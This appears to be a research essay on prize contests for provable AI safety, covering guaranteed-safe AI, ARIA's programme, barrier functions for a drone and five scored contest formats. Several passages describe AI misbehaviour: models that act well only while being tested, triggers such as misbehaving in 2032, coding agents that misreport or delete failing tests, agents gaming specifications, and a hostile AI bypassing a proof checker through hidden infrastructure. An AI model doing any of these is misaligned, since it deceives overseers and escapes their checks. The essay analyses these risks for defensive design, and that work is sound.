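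He considers the proof itself the best evidence that those definitions are right. That is reasonable for a classification, since a wrong definition would probably leave a group off the list and make the theorem false. The argument would be weak for a safety guarantee, because if the organisers of the drone contest forgot gusts or left out one of the people, the statement would become easier to prove. A successful proof would then be no sign that they had got the statement right. AI safety also has no equivalent of Mathlib, and researchers have not spent a century agreeing on what its terms mean.

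Long machine-written proofs change how an organiser should spend the budget. Until recently, the proof took most of the work. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, reports that engineers on seL4, a verified operating system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. Langley expects language models to take over much of that work, because the form of the proof hardly matters once the statement is right. People are still needed to get the statement right. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, welcome large-scale formalisation but warn that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage.

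Organisers could therefore hold a first round that awards prizes only for finding faults in the statement. An entrant might show that its assumptions contradict each other, or describe a flight that satisfies the rule and still injures someone. The organisers would then fix the statement and open the contest for proofs. If someone found a flaw after the contest had been won, the organisers could correct it and ask for a new proof, which would have been impractical when a proof took years. They would have to say beforehand whether the first winner would keep the money.

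The organisers of the drone competition could probably do without Clay's demand for understanding, because a buyer wants to know that the drone is safe and can rely on the checker to verify the proof. But the buyer must be able to read the statement being proved, including every assumption about wind, sensors and people. Limiting the length of the statement and its definitions may therefore be more useful than any limit on the proof.

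## Stating an AI safety property that a contest could check

A claim that an AI system is safe usually depends on what happens after the system acts. Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, which is only about numbers, such a claim can't be proved until someone describes the relevant part of the outside world mathematically. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the best-known plan for doing so, called guaranteed safe AI.

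### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The plan has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the chance that it doesn't. For the drone that must stay two metres from people, the world model would contain the equations of motion and the limits on the wind, and the specification would be the two-metre rule.

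The model has to cover every effect that matters to the specification, and its simplifications should overstate the danger if possible. The AI system can remain a black box, provided the verifier can show that the system's outputs are safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| Component | Low | Middle | High |
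|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
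| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 4 and 5: fuzzing | 9: a sound bound on the chance of failure, or a proof that it is zero |

A verifier at level 10 also produces a proof short enough for people to read. A 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be at level 9, which is enough if people trust the checker. Strong guarantees start at level 8, so the fuzzing that found most flaws in DARPA's contests falls well short.

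The grades do not measure feasibility. Nobody knows how to write a level 7 specification, while the two-metre rule, at level 3, takes one line. A contest therefore needs a verifier near the top of the verifier scale, but a modest specification is enough.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence, and compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a better argument for theory than for proof, because bridge engineers rely on estimates and safety margins.

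### Proofs down to the hardware

Max Tegmark of MIT and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research, who both contributed to the 2024 paper, made a more ambitious case in 2023. They argued that even a superintelligent system can't do what is provably impossible, so powerful computers should run only programs that have a proof of safety.

The hardware would need proofs too, since attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the chips. As Dalrymple and colleagues summarise the plan, engineers would start with simple parts such as sensors and memory, prove that each meets its specification, and combine them into larger systems whose proofs build on those of the parts. Early products might include a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, or an AI chip that works only in a permitted location and erases its secret keys if anyone tampers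 with it.

The argument is logically sound, but "provably impossible" means impossible in the model. If a chip leaks its keys through a radio signal that the model doesn't include, the proof doesn't rule out the leak.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes replacing a neural network with code that people can verify. Researchers took a network that had learned to add numbers, automatically extracted its method as Python code, and proved in Dafny that the method adds all numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example but uses it to argue that the law should forbid artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as it forbids selling drugs without them. However, drug companies get their bounds from clinical trials, so the comparison supports statistical guarantees more than proofs.

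### ARIA's change of plan

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple as first director. ARIA originally planned to keep advanced AI inside a secure facility and use it to produce narrower systems with mathematical guarantees. One organisation was to receive £18 million to develop the machine learning.

ARIA cancelled that award shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million to software tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. It then dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. Nora Ammann took over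 as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives another reason for the change. ARIA had hoped for international agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs, but early agreement had come to look less likely.

The same month, ARIA offered £20 million for verified security software. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), describes three to six "blue teams" that use AI to write important software with machine-checked proofs, and an independent "red team" that attacks it. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks for building and proving, one for attack and one for review. ARIA wants the attacks because a specification may be incomplete and the parts of the system that are assumed correct in a proof may fail in use.

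In mid-November 2026, ARIA had not yet announced which teams it would fund and was still accepting applications from blue teams. The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA said it moved away from physical systems because of urgency and to get faster feedback, so the move is only weak evidence that guarantees for such systems are infeasible. But the move also postpones the demonstration that would have best answered the programme's critics.

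### Modelling the physical world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues in detail against the whole approach of provable AI safety. One of his examples is the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers formally verified the onboard software, but their proofs did not cover the landing itself, and a defective transistor could still have made the software fail.

Biology is harder still. According to Dickson, a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds says some proposals need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

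Ammann replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model needs to be sound, not exact. For instance, a model might specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. That can be true even if nobody knows the temperature, and it may be enough for a safety proof. The drone's model likewise needs only an upper limit on the wind, and it can assume that people may walk in any direction at up to some maximum speed.

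Ammann would also add a monitor that compares the model with reality during use and switches to a cautious backup if they diverge. The monitor would be useful even with a real guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor tests the model. This makes one commenter's objection to Ammann's reply, that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless, a weak one. There is less evidence against the same commenter's other claim, that it is "risible" to think useful sound models are feasible. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose simulation represents the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but as Ammann says, it has no certified limit on its error.

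Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the model's unreliability in the guarantee. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a proof covering *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. A drone controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. For this formula to give a risk of one in a million per hour, ε could be no more than about one in 36 billion. To confirm that figure by testing, engineers would need well over a million hours of flight without a modelling error. Many errors would be harmless, so the true risk may be much lower, but the calculation shows that even a small chance of error at each step can greatly weaken a proof's guarantee over many steps.

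Dickson also accuses advocates of promising a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe answers that the 2024 paper allows specifications that include a probability of harm. The criticism is wrong about that paper but right about Tegmark and Omohundro's earlier one, which Dickson quotes as offering certainty that an AI will never lie or invent bioweapons.

The reply about sound models works for machines whose movements engineers can describe with a few numbers, but not yet for biology or persuasion. Another commenter asked how anyone could produce such a model of human psychology. If the model allows any reaction to a message, every message might lead to harm, and the verifier would have to reject them all. Someone would have to justify leaving any reactions out.

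### Defining harm

Dalrymple and colleagues explain why it is hard to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person receiving it. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

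The problem arises even when everything involved is software. A commenter on Dickson's post imagines trying to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in an old MySQL database server somewhere on the internet. Each message the program sends might be harmless on its own, yet a certain sequence could crash the server. A specification that ruled this out would have to describe every system the program might contact, including flaws nobody has discovered.

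The 2024 paper offers several replies. Engineers can sometimes specify how a whole system should behave even when they can't specify one of its parts. For example, they can formally define a collision, though nobody can formally define what it means for a car's camera to recognise a pedestrian correctly. A proof about collisions must then assume something about how often the camera misses people. AI could also suggest specifications and find cases where two of them conflict.

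Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also need formal specifications. This is doubtful, since a human tester can judge an answer harmful without a formal definition. Even if they were right, a contest organiser would still need a rule that a machine can apply. The objection therefore holds for harm in general, but not for harms that engineers can measure, such as a collision.

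### Networks too large to analyse

Large language models are thousands of times bigger than the largest network in VNN-COMP 2026. In the discussion of Dickson's post, a commenter asked Omohundro whether anyone could prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely. Omohundro replied by describing a different goal, in which an untrusted AI would propose a design together with a proof that the design meets stated requirements. A small trusted program would check the proof, so nobody would need to analyse the AI.

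This is the strongest of the published replies, and the recent machine-written mathematical proofs support it. It covers only outputs that someone can specify, such as programs and control settings, so it leaves out most conversation. It also fails if the AI can act without going through the checker. When the commenter suggested that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden location, Omohundro agreed that the issue was "potentially huge". Hatfield-Dodds welcomes using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

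### A barrier function for the drone

A *barrier function* assigns a number to every state of a system. The number is negative in every unsafe state, and if it starts at zero or above, it never drops below zero, so the system never enters an unsafe state. Barrier functions can be used to prove that a moving machine stays safe, much as invariants are used to prove properties of a loop.

Suppose the drone is flying straight towards a person who is standing still. Let *d* be the distance between them in metres and *v* the drone's speed towards the person in metres per second. Engineers have found that a wind below ten metres per second never accelerates the drone by more than 1 m/s². Emergency thrust pushes the drone away from the person at 4 m/s², so even in the worst wind it slows by at least 3 m/s². At that rate it needs *v*²/6 metres to stop. The barrier function is the room that would be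 left after stopping:

```
h = d − 2 − v²/6
```

If the drone is moving away from the person, the last term is 0. The drone may fly however it likes while `h` is 0.5 or more, but must use emergency thrust whenever `h` is below 0.5. The checker has to confirm three conditions:

- **Safe start:** `h` is at least 0 in every permitted starting state. At 20 metres and 6 m/s, for example, it is 20 − 2 − 6 = 12.
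- **Unsafe states:** `h` is negative whenever *d* is below 2. This holds because *d* − 2 is then negative, and subtracting *v*²/6 can't raise it.
- **No crossing:** while `h` is below 0.5, no permitted wind can make it fall.

To check the last condition, let *a* be the rate at which the drone slows. Each second, the distance shrinks by *v* and the stopping distance shrinks by *va*/3, so `h` changes at a rate of *va*/3 − *v*. This is never negative if *a* is at least 3. If the drone is moving away, `h` rises with the distance. At 8 metres and 6 m/s, where `h` is exactly 0, the numbers are:

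| Push from the wind | Slowing (*a*) | Change in `h` per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² away from the person | 5 m/s² | +4 |
| None | 4 m/s² | +2 |
| 1 m/s² towards the person | 3 m/s² | 0 |
| 1.5 m/s² towards the person | 2.5 m/s² | −1 |

The last row breaks the model's assumption about the wind. With that push, the drone would need 7.2 metres to stop and would end up 0.8 metres from the person, even though the proof is correct. The model also assumes that the thrust starts instantly. At 6 m/s, a delay of a tenth of a second uses up 0.6 metres, more than the half-metre margin.

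In this design, a neural network of any size can fly the drone while `h` is 0.5 or more, because a simple program takes over below that. Ammann's reply describes a similar arrangement, in which an advanced controller may act only while a simpler one could still recover. If an entrant wants the network to brake as well, a verifier must show that the network commands at least 4 m/s² of thrust away from the person in every state where `h` is below 0.5. The tools in VNN-COMP already try to prove bounds of this kind on small networks.

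For more complicated machines, researchers train a second neural network to serve as the barrier function. Ammann calls this network a neural certificate. Like an invariant, it is much easier to check than to find.

If the wind follows a known probability distribution, a *supermartingale* can bound the chance of an accident. This quantity is never negative, and its expected value never rises as the system runs. If it starts at 0.000001 and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, the chance of ever entering an unsafe state is at most one in a million. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a University of Birmingham group that is developing supermartingale certificates.

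### Which properties a contest could score now

A property is generally easier to score if its formal statement mentions less of the outside world.

| Property | Formal statement | Certificate | Checker | Gap between the result and real safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written code does its job | Every permitted input gives an output that meets the specification | A proof in Lean, Dafny or Verus | Lean's kernel, or the Dafny or Verus verifier | A wrong specification, faulty hardware, attacks outside the model |
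| A network is locally robust | Every input within ε of a given one gets the same label | A division into cases, with bounds for each | A program that recalculates the bounds | Wrong labels, and all other inputs |
| A learned controller is safe in a stated model | No permitted disturbance leads from a starting state to an unsafe one | A barrier function | A constraint solver, with a network verifier if needed | Any difference between the model and the machine |
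| A model seldom fails on a stated kind of input | On an input drawn from distribution *D*, the chance of failure is at most *p* | The results on a random sample | A program that draws the sample and recognises failures | Inputs from elsewhere, and failures the program misses |
| An AI does not deceive | None that researchers agree on | None | None | No formal result to compare with real safety |

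**AI-written code** is ready for a contest. One of ARIA's suggested targets is the software that decides which devices on a private network may connect to each other. The proof would show that only authorised devices can reach a given machine, and that this stays true when someone adds a device, changes a key or withdraws access. It would assume that the encryption works and that the system issuing identities is trustworthy. ARIA estimates that only 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that don't rely on deceiving people or compromising suppliers, so even perfect code would not prevent most of that cost.

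**Local robustness** is also ready, at least for small networks, provided the rules require a certificate with every "proved" answer.

Learned controllers are ready for a contest if the organisers supply a model of the physical system. The organisers can then score each proof automatically, but they should test the winning controller on a real machine before anyone calls it safe.

**Probabilistic bounds** are the only option in the table that works for the largest models, because the referee only has to run the model. If a model fails on at least one input in a thousand, its chance of passing 6,905 independent random tests is below 0.1%. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence, the referee needs about 6.9 million tests. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a car which drives a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles.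 The word "probably" is about right, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of driving that far without one.

The organisers must draw the sample after entries close and limit resubmissions, or a bad model could pass by luck. The result applies only to the stated distribution. An attacker chooses unusual inputs, and a model that recognises it is being tested might behave well only during the test.

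**"Does not deceive"** is not yet a property a contest could check, because deception depends on what the AI believes and what it wants someone else to believe, and nobody can read either reliably enough for a proof. A contest could score a narrow substitute, for example that a coding agent never reports a passed test when the log records a failure. The checker would need only the log and the report, in a fixed format. But an agent could satisfy this rule and still mislead its user by deleting the difficult tests before running the rest. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such substitutes tend to fail once a capable system optimises for them, and a prize would give entrants a reason to optimise for them.

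## Candidate formats for a contest in provable AI safety

Several organisations pay for machine-checked software, and a few run open contests whose rules could be reused in an AI safety contest. Most of this work concerns ordinary code, not the behaviour of AI systems.

### Contests and programmes already under way

In November 2024 the Rust Foundation and Amazon Web Services (AWS) began offering rewards for proofs about the standard library of the Rust programming language. The library has about 34,000 functions. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026) describes how the organisers split the work into challenges, each with a target, success criteria and a reward. People wrote almost all of the first year's proofs by hand, and by October 2025 progress had levelled off. AWS engineers then built a tool that generates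 the proof tasks. It verified 11,970 functions, about ten times as many as 15 months of manual work had covered.

That total would be a poor way to score a contest, because only 989 functions, about 3% of the library, have been proved to meet a full contract. A full contract states what a function requires and what it does in return. The tool checked some of the others with no stated conditions on their inputs, a result the Rust Foundation calls "a useful triage signal, not yet a complete safety proof".

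*Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes two contests that the investment firm Paradigm runs on a compiler for Solidity, a language for programs that handle money on blockchains. In Spec Hunt, entrants earn points for programs on which Paradigm's formal description of Solidity disagrees with the real compiler. In the other contest, entrants make the verified part of Paradigm's compiler more efficient and must still prove the same theorem about it. Paradigm expects some entrants to exploit gaps in the verification and hopes the contests will expose those gaps.

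The Ethereum Foundation (2026) runs a permanent challenge, better.codes, for proofs about cryptography. Systems in use aim for 128-bit security, but they fully reach it only if certain unproved conjectures are true. Entrants try to raise the level of security that mathematicians can prove, so a partial improvement counts. The foundation's separate Proximity Prize rewards proving or disproving the conjectures.

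For neural networks, the closest contest to VNN-COMP comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest in which entrants receive the weights of a small network and must estimate its average output over random inputs with limited computing. The weights are random instead of trained, which makes the problem easier. ARC hopes the methods will eventually help estimate how often an AI system does something rare and dangerous. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random tests would probably miss that. The entries are estimates with no proved limit on their error, so the contest is a step towards guarantees but does not produce any.

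AIcrowd, which hosts the White-Box Estimation Challenge, multiplies an entry's error by the share of the computing budget the entry used, counting any share below half as half. An entry that crashes is scored as if it had predicted all zeros. Each team's final entry then runs on networks that nobody has seen. In June 2026, the prize pool rose to more than $150,000 and the organisers made the network four times deeper, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

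In ARIA's call for verified security software, part of Ammann's programme, each blue team gets about £2.5 million to £3.5 million and the red team gets £2 million to £3 million. The red team can watch the blue teams' work throughout, and no organisation may be on both sides. Blue teams keep ownership of their software but must publish every specification and proof.

ARIA also planned an open arena for AI agents, to launch in October 2026. Under ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), each agent would have a task and a security policy, and some entrants would score only by making other agents break their policies. The scores would come from observed behaviour rather than proofs. An agent that never interacts with anyone leaks nothing but is useless, so ARIA intends to plot security and usefulness separately. The tentative prizes are £250,000 a quarter and £1 million a season.

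Other efforts are funded projects with no contest:

- DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems* is a programme to help ordinary software engineers write code that is easy to verify and repair its proofs when the code changes.
- Galois' *High Voltage*, which a RAND centre funds, is an attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of deployed Linux networking code with AI help.
- Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean's developers are trying to verify the Signal messaging protocol and its Rust code, according to slides from Lean FRO (2026).

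Public money for a contest may also become available in the United States. A bill summarised by Senator Booker's office (2026) would require the National Science Foundation to run AI competitions with prizes of at least $1 million and to define success metrics and validation methods for each. The AI-specific examples are bias, content provenance and explainability, but a safety guarantee would fit these requirements better than any of them.

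Only one of the five formats below, writing verified programs from given specifications, closely matches existing contests. The other four are proof-backed patches, certified learned controllers, paid refutation of guarantees, and specification writing with planted faults. They combine parts of existing efforts, but nobody seems to run a contest in any of them. All point values and sums of money are suggestions.

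### Verified programs from given specifications

The organisers publish a formal specification, and each entrant submits a program with a proof that it meets the specification. This format would suit one of ARIA's suggested targets, the software that decides which devices on a private network may connect. The specification could be that no unauthorised device ever gets a connection. A proof checker such as Lean's comparator accepts or rejects each proof. The organisers then send each accepted program a hidden set of requests and award up to 100 points based on how many it handles correctly.

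An entrant who submits nothing scores 0. A program that refuses every request is harder to deal with because it meets the specification. If the hidden set has 600 requests that the program should grant and 400 that it should refuse, refusing them all earns 40 points. The organisers can prevent this by scoring only the 600 requests that should be granted, which loses nothing because the proof already covers the refusals. A better fix is to add to the specification that every authorised device gets its connection.

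Paradigm's compiler has the same weakness. Its theorem states that any program the compiler produces behaves like the source program, so a compiler that rejected every source program would satisfy the theorem. Paradigm checks for this with hidden test programs.

A vacuous specification would do the most damage. An entrant can't change the organisers' specification but might add a false assumption, such as 0 = 1, and use it to prove the safety of a program that grants every request, which would then score 100. *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark* describes a good defence, used by a programmer who added tasks in SPARK, a language for verified software. The programmer gave the checker deliberately bad entries, including wrong code, added assumptions and switched-off checking, to confirm that it rejected them. The checker also fails any entry for which the verifier generated no checks,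 a mistake the programmer had once made.

Organisers need large tasks, because a fairly small language model on one desktop computer solved 25 of those 26. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives a better idea of what is now possible. AI agents wrote security software, including encryption and a messaging client, and the verifier confirmed 49,280 separate conditions. Supervising the agents cost roughly 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand. Tests with known answers, trials with other software and human review still found some defects that the verifier had missed. A contest should therefore keep hidden tests even when every entry has a proof.

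A general language model working in a loop with the verifier would probably win. Success would show that people can use code of a certain size from an untrusted AI without reading it, provided they have read the specification.

### Proof-backed patches for real code

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem showed that proofs about real code no longer have to be rare. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, the service that supplied the build instructions and harnesses for the AIxCC final.

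Each of Claude's 239 proofs covers every input under 64 MB for one harness, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. The proofs concern whether the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

An organiser could plant flaws in these libraries, as DARPA did, and ask for a patch with a proof that no input under the size limit makes the harness fail. The same short statement of what to prove would work for every flaw. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* is a precedent for this approach. The researchers defined a correct translation once and could check every instance automatically. As a result, AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof language to another with about two person-days of human work.

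Working on compiled code also avoids translating C into a language such as Dafny. But the proofs assume a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, and most phones and servers use other processors. The organisers would have to accept that limitation or pay for models of those processors too.

The organisers might offer 3 points for a patch that passes the tests and 7 more for the proof, so that teams without a prover still have a reason to enter. The easiest way to cheat is to submit a patch that makes the program exit at once. To discourage this, the organisers can multiply the score by the share of hidden inputs on which the patched program gives the same output as their own correct version. A patch that exits at once would match few or no outputs, so it would keep few or none of its 10 points.

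The AI companies' own models would probably win, since Claude has already produced proofs like these. A successful entry would show that one entry point to a library is free of one class of failure. An attacker could still use another entry point or exploit a flaw the harness doesn't check for.

### Learned controllers in a published simulator

For the drone that must stay two metres from people, the organisers would publish the simulator's equations, the permitted starting positions and some practice deliveries. Each entrant would submit a controller, which could include a neural network, and a barrier function to show that the drone keeps its distance in any wind up to a limit the entrant chooses. A constraint solver, with a network verifier if necessary, would check the barrier function for every permitted starting position. The organisers would then use the simulator to fly deliveries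 that entrants have not seen.

The score could be the proved wind limit as a share of ten metres per second, multiplied by the share of deliveries completed, times 100. The next table compares this with a simple average of the two shares.

| Entry | Proved wind limit | Deliveries completed | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing submitted | None | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| A drone that never takes off | 10 m/s | 0% | 0 | 50 |
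| A proof that covers only still air | 0 m/s | 100% | 0 | 50 |
| An honest beginner | 4 m/s | 50% | 20 | 45 |
| A strong entry | 8 m/s | 70% | 56 | 75 |

Multiplying the scores gives 0 to both a drone that never takes off and a vacuous proof, while averaging them ranks both above an honest beginner's entry. Fixing the starting positions also matters, because an entrant who chose them could prove safety for an empty set.

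Another cheat exploits the gaps between the simulator's checks. If the simulator checks the drone's position only every tenth of a second, a drone flying at 40 metres per second moves four metres between checks. It could be two metres in front of a person at one check and two metres past them at the next, having flown straight through them. The proof therefore has to cover the time between checks.

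A network backed by a simple emergency-braking program would probably win. That is a good result if the organisers want safe drones, but if they want progress in verifying networks, they need a separate prize for entries in which the network also does the braking. A win would show only that the controller is safe in the contest simulator, so the organisers should also test the leading entries in an unpublished simulator with gusts, delays and faulty sensors, and publish those results next to the scores.

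### Paying people to refute guarantees

In this format, a team publishes a guarantee and puts down a deposit, and anyone else can claim a bounty by submitting a counterexample. For the drone, a counterexample would be a pattern of wind, within the stated limit, that pushes the drone too close to a person in the simulator. The referee only has to replay it to check it. This is the only format here that would let teams make claims nobody can yet prove.

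Suppose a team earns $10,000 if its guarantee survives for six months and loses a $90,000 deposit if someone refutes it. Let *p* be the chance that the guarantee is true and *q* the chance that someone finds a counterexample if it is false. The team loses its deposit with probability (1 − *p*) × *q* and otherwise earns the reward, so on average it gains:

```
10,000 − (1 − p) × q × 100,000
```

This is above zero when *p* is greater than 1 − 0.1/*q*.

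| Chance that refuters find a false guarantee (*q*) | Confidence at which a claim pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | Above 90% |
| 80% | Above 87.5% |
| 50% | Above 80% |
| 20% | Above 50% |
| 10% | Any claim that might be true |

If refuters find only one in ten false guarantees, a team can publish a guarantee it knows is false and break even on average. The organisers would have to raise the deposit to $190,000 to restore the 90% threshold if refuters find half of the false guarantees. Requiring 99% confidence would take a $990,000 deposit even if refuters never miss, which would exclude most university teams. The organisers could require a machine-checked proof from those teams instead of a large deposit.

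The refuters also need a reason to look for false guarantees, and their expected reward falls as the guarantees improve. Suppose they receive $70,000 of each lost deposit, 10% of guarantees are false, and a thorough search finds half of those. A search is then worth 0.1 × 0.5 × $70,000, or $3,500, on average. If the teams improve and only 1% of their guarantees are false, a search is worth $350, and few people would bother.

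Planting false guarantees with known counterexamples is a good remedy. If the organisers plant one guarantee in five and 1% of the rest are false, a search is again worth about $7,300. The organisers can also use the plants to estimate *q*. If refuters break 16 of 20, *q* is about 80%, as long as the planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. The sponsor has to pay the bounties on the plants. ARIA avoids the problem differently, by paying its red team for each eight-week cycle whether or not it breaks anything, but the team then earns nothing extra for finding one more flaw.

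Keeping the bounty below the deposit stops a team from profiting by publishing a false guarantee and having a friend refute it, since the two together would lose $20,000. The easiest remaining way to cheat is to guarantee something true but worthless, such as that the drone never breaks the sound barrier. The organisers should therefore publish the list of guarantees they will pay for.

Teams with provers would have the safest claims, and AI-driven search would probably find most of the counterexamples. A surviving guarantee would have withstood a known amount of searching, but even a large amount might not expose a model that misbehaves only in 2032.

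### Writing specifications

Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that, with proofs now easier to produce, the bottleneck is specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Paradigm found the same with its compiler. AI agents wrote all the code and proofs for about $150,000, but people had to decide which specification changes were acceptable, because the agents tended to drift from the goal or game it.

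In this format, entrants receive a description in ordinary language and write a formal specification. The organisers have a hidden collection of faulty and good systems. To make checking easier, they can record how each system behaves and test whether the recordings satisfy the specification. The nearest existing contest is VerifyThis (2026), which uses human judges. Its 2026 prize for the most impressive use of AI went to Nicolas Klose's NaginAI (VerifyThis' *Latest Awards* (2026)).

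Suppose the hidden collection has ten good drones and 20 faulty ones. Of the faulty drones, 12 fly too close to people, five never deliver anything, and three drop their parcels on someone's head. A suitable score is:

```
100 × (share of faulty systems rejected + share of good systems accepted − 1)
```

The two-metre rule alone rejects 12 of the 20 faulty drones and accepts all ten good ones, for a score of 60. Adding a rule that the parcel must arrive within ten minutes rejects the five faulty drones that never deliver. It also rejects a good drone that waited 11 minutes for a crowd to pass, so the score becomes 100 × (0.85 + 0.9 − 1), or 75.

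Under the formula above, a specification that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0, and one that rejects half the systems at random scores 0 on average. Multiplying the two shares would also give 0 in the first two cases, but it would give 25 in the third.

An entrant could cheat by writing a specification that recognises the practice examples instead of the fault. Testing specifications on hidden systems prevents most of this, provided the faulty systems share no irrelevant trait, such as a file format, that a specification could detect instead. Limiting the specification's length would also help.

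Real software could supply some of the hidden material. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find bugs that break a program's unwritten rules but rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect. The simplest methods worked best. Some of the tests used historical bugs, and a contest organiser could use them too, with the version before each fix as a faulty system and the version after it as a good one. The organiser would have to disguise both versions, since models may have seen the fix in training.

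The winning entry will probably use a language model to draft many specifications and test them on the practice examples, with a person choosing among the best. Atlas Computing, a US nonprofit, has funding to build a tool that generates, reviews and validates specifications, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Evan Miyazono*.

A high score would show that the specification catches the faults the organisers thought of. Spec Hunt suggests that organisers could find the others by paying people for systems that satisfy the specification but are still wrong. Spec Hunt uses the real Solidity compiler to settle disputes, but a contest in AI safety would usually have no such reference, so people would have to judge each case. That is slow, but each judgement would improve the specification for later users.

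### The formats compared

| Format | Entrant submits | Checker | Hidden material | Cheapest cheat | Likely winner | What success would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified programs | A program and a proof | A proof checker | Requests the program should grant | An extra assumption, or a program that refuses everything | A language model with a verifier | AI-written code meets a stated specification |
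| Proof-backed patches | A patch and a proof | A proof checker, then output comparison | Inputs with known correct outputs | A program that exits at once | An AI company's best model | One route into a library can't crash it |
| Learned controllers | A controller and a barrier function | A constraint solver and a network verifier | Deliveries, and a harsher simulator | A drone that never takes off | A network with a simple emergency program | Safety in the simulator |
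| Paid refutation | A guarantee and a deposit, or a counterexample | A replay of the counterexample | Planted false guarantees | A true but worthless guarantee | Provers on one side, AI search on the other | The guarantee withstood a measured search |
| Specification writing | A formal specification | A test on recorded behaviour | Faulty and good systems | A rule that recognises the examples | A language model with a human editor | The specification catches the faults the organisers expected |

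A contest in verified programs would be the easiest to organise, because the checkers and many specifications already exist. A contest in specification writing needs no prover, but assembling good hidden systems would take most of the budget. Paid refutation has the highest legal and financial risk, since entrants could lose their own money.

### The case against holding such a contest

A contest pays for what a machine can check, so it may attract talented people to work on properties that are provable but unimportant. None of the five formats would reveal whether an AI system is deceiving its developers. Even within a well-chosen task, entrants may earn points in ways that don't help the sponsor. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry in ARC's challenge that scored 4.2 times better than a random-sampling reference. The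 entry runs every network on the same carefully spaced set of inputs and uses a fast method of multiplying matrices, but ARC had hoped for methods that analyse each network's weights.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) anticipated this and set aside $30,000 to award, at its own discretion, to the methods that most improve its understanding. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* warn that ARC is less interested in methods that rely on heavy sampling, finely tuned constants or code that nobody can follow. A judged prize is a reasonable way to discourage unimportant methods. To avoid rewarding proofs of unimportant properties, the organisers need a buyer, such as a hospital that would fly the winning drone, to confirm before the contest that the guarantee would change a decision. Neither remedy makes deception provable, so the objection still holds for the AI risks that are hardest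 to define.

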